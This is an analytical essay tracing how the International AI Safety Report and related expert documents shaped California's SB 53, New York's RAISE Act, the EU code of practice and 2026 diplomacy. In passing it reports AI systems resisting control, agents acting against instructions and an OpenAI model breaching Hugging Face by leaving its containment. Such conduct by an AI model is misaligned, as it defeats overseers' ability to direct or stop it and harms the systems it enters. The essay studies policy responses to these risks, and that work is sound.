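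Experts also disagree about the speed of AI progress, and the likelihood of loss of control partly depends on that speed. But in the February report's pilot study, one group of forecasters gave a sharp acceleration a 20% chance and the other gave it 8%. Those estimates are much closer together than "implausible" and "likely". Some experts may disagree less than their words suggest, and the report's writers could ask them for numbers on loss of control too.

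Published criticism comes from both directions, though most of it addresses claims about AI risk in general rather than a particular document. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." He contributed to none of the six documents, while Bengio and Hinton both worked on the report. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in more detail that policies designed for speculative catastrophes could concentrate control over AI in a few hands and make society less resilient to ordinary harms. In this view, a report on "emerging risks" gives too much space to the wrong risks, even if its claims are carefully hedged.

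The Shanghai statement of July 2025 expressed more alarm than any of the six documents. The scientists who signed it thought some existing systems were already able and inclined to resist control. Seven months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models showed only rudimentary forms of such behaviour, in specific laboratory settings.

Bengio and Hinton put their names to both documents. They may have seen no contradiction, since an experiment can show an inclination that is too weak to matter yet. But the difference in emphasis suggests that some contributors are considerably more worried than the report they helped write implies. The report probably falls between the views of its most alarmed and most sceptical contributors, since both had to accept the text, but that does not make it right.

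### Scientists can agree when governments do not

The scientific disagreement about loss of control does not seem to divide American scientists from Chinese ones. Yao and Zhang, who work in Beijing, have campaigned on extreme risks with Russell, who works in California, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who work in New Jersey, doubt those risks. Scientists in the two countries can evidently agree more with each other than with colleagues at home. But these are only a few well-known people, and Chinese scientists may find it harder to criticise their government's policy in public.

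Governments have not made a comparable commitment. According to Mila, the co-chairs of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described its report as a common baseline that every government could use. On the panel's website, Secretary-General António Guterres calls it science "available to every government". A government can receive the report and send a delegation to discuss it without ever saying whether it believes the findings.

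Agreement among scientists and agreement among governments can move in opposite directions. In February 2026 the United States declined to back a report that American scientists had helped write, then joined China in signing the Delhi declaration, which left open how dangerous AI is.

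## What governments did with the documents

Governments that never endorsed the International AI Safety Report could still use it, for instance by quoting it in a debate or copying its terms into a bill. Some of this use is publicly traceable, most clearly in California, where a group of experts working for the governor used the report's description of AI's dangers, which then appeared in the opening of a state law. Elsewhere, officials mostly cited the report as background or wrote similar rules without mentioning it.

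### Citation in Australia and New York

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the 2026 edition's findings on a web page that also names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. The department notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, but adds that the uncertainty about AI's progress highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management practices. This is a mild policy conclusion of the kind Yoshua Bengio's team had to avoid, and the department does not connect it to any Australian rule.

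A New York state senator used the report to argue for his Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which required the largest AI developers to have safety plans and disclose serious incidents. On the day the bill passed the Senate, Gounardes (2025) quoted the January 2025 edition on "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" and society losing control over AI in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. He presented these as warnings about near-future systems, but left out that experts disagreed about the evidence and that some thought such dangers were decades away.

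The report was also only one of several sources in Gounardes's press release, which linked to OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and to accounts of criminals using American models for scams and cybercrime. The release shows how he defended the bill in public but gives little evidence of where its provisions came from.

### How the evidence dilemma reached California

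In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state on what to do instead. In June 2025 their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which states that its account of AI's capabilities and risks will "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report.

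Governments adopted the International AI Safety Report's three classes of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and its distinction between established harms and harms for which evidence was still emerging. They also quoted its statement of the evidence dilemma.

Bommasani and colleagues used the dilemma to argue for measures that produce evidence. A state can require developers to publish information about their safety practices, let outside researchers examine models, and collect reports of accidents. The state then finds out sooner if a suspected danger is real. If the danger isn't real, companies have done some extra paperwork, but the state hasn't banned a useful product. The California group was free to recommend such measures, but the International AI Safety Report's mandate did not allow it to do so.

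Besides the dilemma, their case for transparency relied on history, including tobacco companies' suppression of independent research and oil companies' internal documents on climate change. Their newer evidence came from AI developers and included Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the International AI Safety Report came out.

The Californian group also had personal links to the international documents. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic who advised him, reviewed the group's draft. Dawn Song of Berkeley, a senior adviser to the group, had served on the committee that planned the first Singapore Consensus. Any ideas these texts share may have spread through conversation as well as reading.

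The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the material further for state legislators in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of Newsom's next AI bill for a hearing that September. At least eight footnotes cite the International AI Safety Report, usually with page numbers. The committee used the report's definition of artificial general intelligence, its projection of the computing power used in training, its three classes of risk and its evidence dilemma.

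The committee's analysis describes the three classes in almost the same way as Bommasani and colleagues, so the committee probably worked from the Californian summary and cited the original. Bommasani and colleagues had put large-scale effects on the labour market among the risks with unclear evidence, but the committee listed "workforce displacement" among the risks that had already had an impact. A legislator who read only the analysis would have thought the evidence on jobs was slightly stronger than the International AI Safety Report had found.

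### Funding and testing in Singapore

Evidence on funding is much weaker. Opening the second Singapore exchange in May 2026, Teo said her government was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the research projects in the Singapore Consensus. She did not name an amount or a funder. The offers could have come from a ministry, a company or a foundation, and whoever made them may have planned to support the same research anyway.

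The Consensus is so broad that almost any grant for technical AI safety would match something in it, so its influence on funding is hard to check. A call for proposals that cited the Consensus as the reason for choosing a subject would be better evidence, especially if the funder had not supported that subject before.

In the same speech, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers. This fits the Consensus, which calls for a more rigorous science of measurement, but she did not cite it as a reason for the programme. She said that the government wants companies deploying AI to have it properly tested, and that these companies ask which testers they can trust. Singapore had also introduced AI Verify earlier to encourage responsible testing. The programme therefore looks like a continuation of its industrial policy, although discussions with the scientists may have influenced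 the details.

### What California wrote into law

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives its main requirements:

- A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its most powerful models.
- With each new model of this kind, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.
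- Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody's life is in immediate danger.
- They may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

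The legislature explained its reasons in 16 opening findings. It named the Californian group in one and the group's report in another, but did not name the International AI Safety Report in any. Legislators nevertheless used that report's language in one finding, writing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Malicious uses and malfunctions are two of the three classes of risk in Bengio's report, and the three examples are among the four dangers that Gounardes had quoted from it. Legislators left out the fourth, large-scale effects on the labour market. The wording very likely came through Bommasani and colleagues, who had summarised the same passage.

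The Californian experts' own influence is far more visible. Five of the findings repeat their principles almost word for word. The experts wrote that "adverse event reporting systems" help to monitor AI after its release, and the legislators changed only the name, to "incident reporting systems".

The legislators kept the experts' advice where it met little resistance, but settled much of the rest by bargaining. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and the public sharing of information as ways to increase transparency. The legislators copied the sentence but left out third-party evaluations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they had also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet the concerns of the bill's opponents.

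Other parts of the law have different origins. SB 1047 used the same threshold to define a powerful model, 10²⁶ training operations, in the 2024 legislative session, before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. The idea of a published safety framework came from the companies. The legislature noted in its findings that major developers already had such frameworks, and according to a press release on the California State Senate website, SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

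The International AI Safety Report helped California describe the danger but contributed little to the remedy. It could have a larger role from 2027, when the state's Department of Technology must begin checking every year that the law's definitions reflect technological developments, "scientific literature" and widely accepted standards. If the department cited the report when recommending a new definition, the report could affect which companies the law covers.

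### New York's borrowed text

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, she did so on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) describes the original as prohibiting deployments that pose a risk of critical harm. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that relies mainly on disclosure.

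Much of New York's new text matches SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the required contents of a safety framework. New York is stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and the fine for a repeated violation can reach $3 million. Large developers also have to file a statement with a new state office and pay a share of its costs.

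New York's legislators kept California's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks but cut the end of the sentence, which referred to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and listed the dangers. The deleted wording had come from the International AI Safety Report. The cut made little difference to the law, because its definition of catastrophic risk still covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control.

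The report's influence in New York is easy to overestimate. The bill's sponsor quoted it in June, but the final provisions came largely from California, where the report had been only one of several influences.

### Europe's code of practice

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code that helps AI developers comply with its AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, one of three, is for the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Bengio was one of the independent experts who led its drafting.

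The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) never mentions the International AI Safety Report. It does name a report by RAND, the American research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft, and it names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a possible source of information about risks, provided the EU's AI Office endorses it for that purpose. The chapter suggests literature reviews as one way of gathering information, so a company can consult the International AI Safety Report, but the chapter does not instruct it to do so.

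The chapter requires companies to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All four appear in the International AI Safety Report, but the drafters derived them from the AI Act and unspecified "international approaches".

The definitions differ too. In the code, loss of control means that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio's January 2025 report defined it more narrowly, requiring also that people have no clear path to regaining control. An agent that ignored its operators for an hour before they stopped it might meet the code's definition but not the report's. Although Bengio helped to lead both projects, the code does not simply copy the report.

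The two texts are closer in how they handle uncertainty. The report named triggers set in advance and proof of safety before release as two ways to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies that sign the code do a version of both. They define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards they would need at each level. Before releasing the model, they must explain in detail why its remaining risks are acceptable. The company makes the first judgement, but the AI Office sees the reasoning.

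This resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. Several companies already had frameworks with risk levels. The drafters used the precautionary principle, an older idea in European law, to justify acting on incomplete evidence, and they did not use the term "evidence dilemma".

A better way to check is to compare drafts of the code from before and after the report came out. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs say they worked for nine months and through several rounds of drafting. They must therefore have started in about October 2024, three months before the report came out in January 2025. If a passage in the report's distinctive wording first appeared in drafts after that, it would suggest that the report had changed the code.

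Some people also worked on more than one of these projects. Anka Reuel of Stanford helped write the California report and was a vice-chair for the European chapter. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, reviewed the draft of the California report. A regulator can pick up a scientific argument from such people without citing the document that contains it.

The chairs and vice-chairs also said the AI Office's staff were excellent but so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a unit to do this. A yearly review of the evidence should be most useful to an office like this, but its staff need time to read it.

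Scientists can also cite government documents. Bengio and colleagues mentioned China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in their November 2025 update, which shows that they knew of the framework but not that its drafters had used their work.

| Text | References to the International AI Safety Report | Closest overlap | Other sources it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government page, 2026 | Whole page | Summary of the findings | None |
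| New York sponsor's press release, June 2025 | One quotation | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | OpenAI; reports of criminal misuse |
| California expert report, June 2025 | Many | Risk classes, evidence dilemma | Company reports, historical cases |
| EU code, safety and security chapter, July 2025 | None | Loss of control and other required risks | AI Act, RAND, network of institutes |
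| Analysis of SB 53 for legislators, September 2025 | At least eight footnotes | Risk classes, evidence dilemma | California expert report, company documents, news |
| SB 53, September 2025 | None | One finding on AI's dangers | California expert report, legislative hearings |

### Whether a document changed a decision

Newsom's change from a veto to a signature is the best candidate for a government decision influenced by a scientific report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, his veto statement had called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then commissioned experts to provide that analysis and signed SB 53, which, according to the Assembly committee, sought to implement their recommendations. When he signed it, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) cited their report and its "science-based analysis".

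Governor Newsom might have signed SB 53 without the report. The bill was much narrower than SB 1047 and cost companies less, which could have been enough to persuade him. The report may have mattered mainly because it gave him a respectable reason to accept regulation after vetoing SB 1047 a year earlier.

If science did change Newsom's decision, the credit belongs mostly to the Californian report, which had fairly clear advantages over the international one. Newsom had asked for it, it came out while the legislature was working on the bill, and it could turn evidence into principles for legislators to copy. Bengio's team had produced much of that evidence, but its mandate did not allow it to make recommendations. An international review without recommendations seems to need a local group that can make them.

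### What the American contrast can test

The federal government stopped backing the International AI Safety Report before the second edition appeared in February 2026. California and New York passed laws on the dangers it describes, but these don't show whether federal backing matters, because both legislatures apparently acted before the withdrawal. The United States still seemed to be on the list of participating countries in late November 2025, two months after Newsom had signed SB 53. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few weeks after that, but New York's legislature had passed it months before.

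Both states acted after the administration had lost interest in AI safety as a subject for diplomacy, as Vice President JD Vance had made clear in Paris in February 2025. Their legislators still cited the report, and they do not seem to have cared whether the administration approved of it.

When introducing the report, the California Assembly committee mentioned Bengio's Turing Award and nearly 100 experts "from 30 countries", while Bommasani and colleagues mentioned the 30 countries and three international organisations that had nominated the advisory panel. Neither pointed out that the United States was one of the countries. Broad international backing helped establish the report as respectable, and losing one country would hardly have changed that description.

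A fairer test would compare how often state legislators cite the 2025 and 2026 editions, adjusting for how long each has been available. If they cite the 2026 edition about as often, federal backing made little difference to the report's use in the states. That result would still apply only to domestic law, because an American diplomat who wants to use the report in talks with China depends on the federal government.

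### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Diplomatic interest in AI's dangers grew quickly in September 2026. On 21 September, twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN for a body that could check compliance with rules on advanced AI. The newsletter writer Linford (2026) reported in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that the body would also bring states together when AI systems crossed defined levels of capability. Neither the United States nor China joined the request, and OpenAI promoted a narrower arrangement led by the United States.

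The idea of acting when AI reaches a defined level of capability resembles the risk thresholds in the Singapore Consensus, and is even closer to the statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in London in April. But companies and the EU's code used similar thresholds, so the diplomats could have got the idea from any of them.

Two days later, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. He based his argument on recent incidents in which AI agents had acted against instructions, and on companies' admissions that their products pose catastrophic risks. He did not name the International AI Safety Report or the UN's scientific panel, although the speech was an obvious opportunity to present their findings.

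He also went well beyond what either document may recommend. He wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and he wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents. Citing the International AI Safety Report might have suggested that its authors supported these policies. A short speech to diplomats also has little room for references, so the omission does not mean he considered the report unimportant.

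His choice of evidence still suggests what he thought would persuade governments. The Council's members had been able to read about loss of control in his reports since January 2025, but he expected incidents they had heard about that summer to be more persuasive. He also told them that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, and he relied on scientists to confirm the warnings, answering that independent experts had validated the behaviour.

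More initiatives followed in November. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside tests and mutual warnings about serious incidents. According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks. The British prime minister's office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. A reference to scientific work in such a text would show that its drafters knew the work, but not that the work had moved them to act, because the summer's incidents could also have done so.

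### Incidents and company warnings as a rival explanation

Governments may have become more worried simply because of alarming events, such as an OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. AFP (2026) reported that fears had intensified by mid-September as employees of major AI companies resigned with warnings about threats to human life. The request to the UN came five days after that report.

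Singapore's experience also fits this explanation. Teo told the scientists in May that her government had just answered questions in Parliament about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised concerns about cyberattacks. Members had asked about a product, and she expected their questions to become more sophisticated as they learned the vocabulary.

The dates give some support to this explanation for the autumn of 2026. But the UN panel's first report and the revised Singapore Consensus also came out in July, so a government that changed its mind in September could have been responding to either the science or the breach. The International AI Safety Report had warned of similar dangers for some 20 months without producing a comparable burst of diplomacy, which makes the documents a less likely cause.

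The events of 2026 cannot explain the American state laws of 2025. California's legislators passed SB 1047 before the first full report and long before the Hugging Face breach, so their interest in catastrophic risk must have had earlier causes. Company warnings more plausibly influenced the later bills, since Gounardes and the Californian experts both cited what OpenAI had found in its own models.

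Company warnings are also hard to separate from scientific reports. Bengio's team uses company test results as evidence, and company staff review its drafts. A legislator who reads about biological risk in the International AI Safety Report may be reading a company's warning with a scientific assessment added. The assessment can matter a great deal if the legislator would otherwise dismiss the warning as advertising.

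One way to reconcile the two explanations is that reports provide language that officials can use once events create a need for it. A minister who has to respond to an incident within days cannot wait for scientists to define the problem, but can immediately use a respected document that already contains a definition, a list of dangers and some possible safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to make a related point, that governments get brief opportunities to shape a technology and early choices are hard to undo.

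Teo described her own position similarly. She and Max Tegmark, an organiser of the first Singapore meeting, had discussed how "unexpectedly" timely their work had become in 12 months. As momentum shifted towards safety, she said, they were "well placed to ride this change". On this account, the scientists prepared for the political change but did not cause it.

California's law fits the account reasonably well. Legislators wanted a new bill because of the veto, and the experts' report supplied much of the language for its findings. But such language can describe a law without determining its rules, since New York removed the borrowed words and kept nearly the same rules.

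### How to tell the explanations apart

Successive drafts of a bill would be the best evidence of what influenced it. Suppose a ministry's bill did not mention loss of control in June 2026 but did in September. If the new section covered situations in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", the ministry would have taken its definition from the International AI Safety Report of February. If it covered AI agents that leave their containment and enter another company's systems, the July breach would be the more likely source. A bill with the report's definition and a preamble about the breach would suggest that the ministry added the section because of the breach but took its wording from the report.

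To show that a report had created the demand, a researcher would need a case that no recent incident could explain. For example, a government might add a rule soon after a new edition came out, in a month without incidents, and cite one of the report's findings as the reason. Comparing countries could also help. News of the Hugging Face breach reached all of them, but only some had a panel member responsible for promoting the report at home. If the governments of those countries acted sooner than the others after the breach, or acted differently, and had been no more concerned about AI beforehand, the report probably contributed.

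Counting citations in policy documents is a simpler method, but the results could be misleading, as California's SB 53 shows. The law does not cite the International AI Safety Report, but legislative analyses cite it in at least eight footnotes, so the result depends on which documents are counted. Either count would miss the borrowed phrase in the law's findings, and neither would show whether a citation was background or a reason for a rule. Interviews with the people who wrote the bill could fill some of these gaps, if they remember where they first read a phrase.
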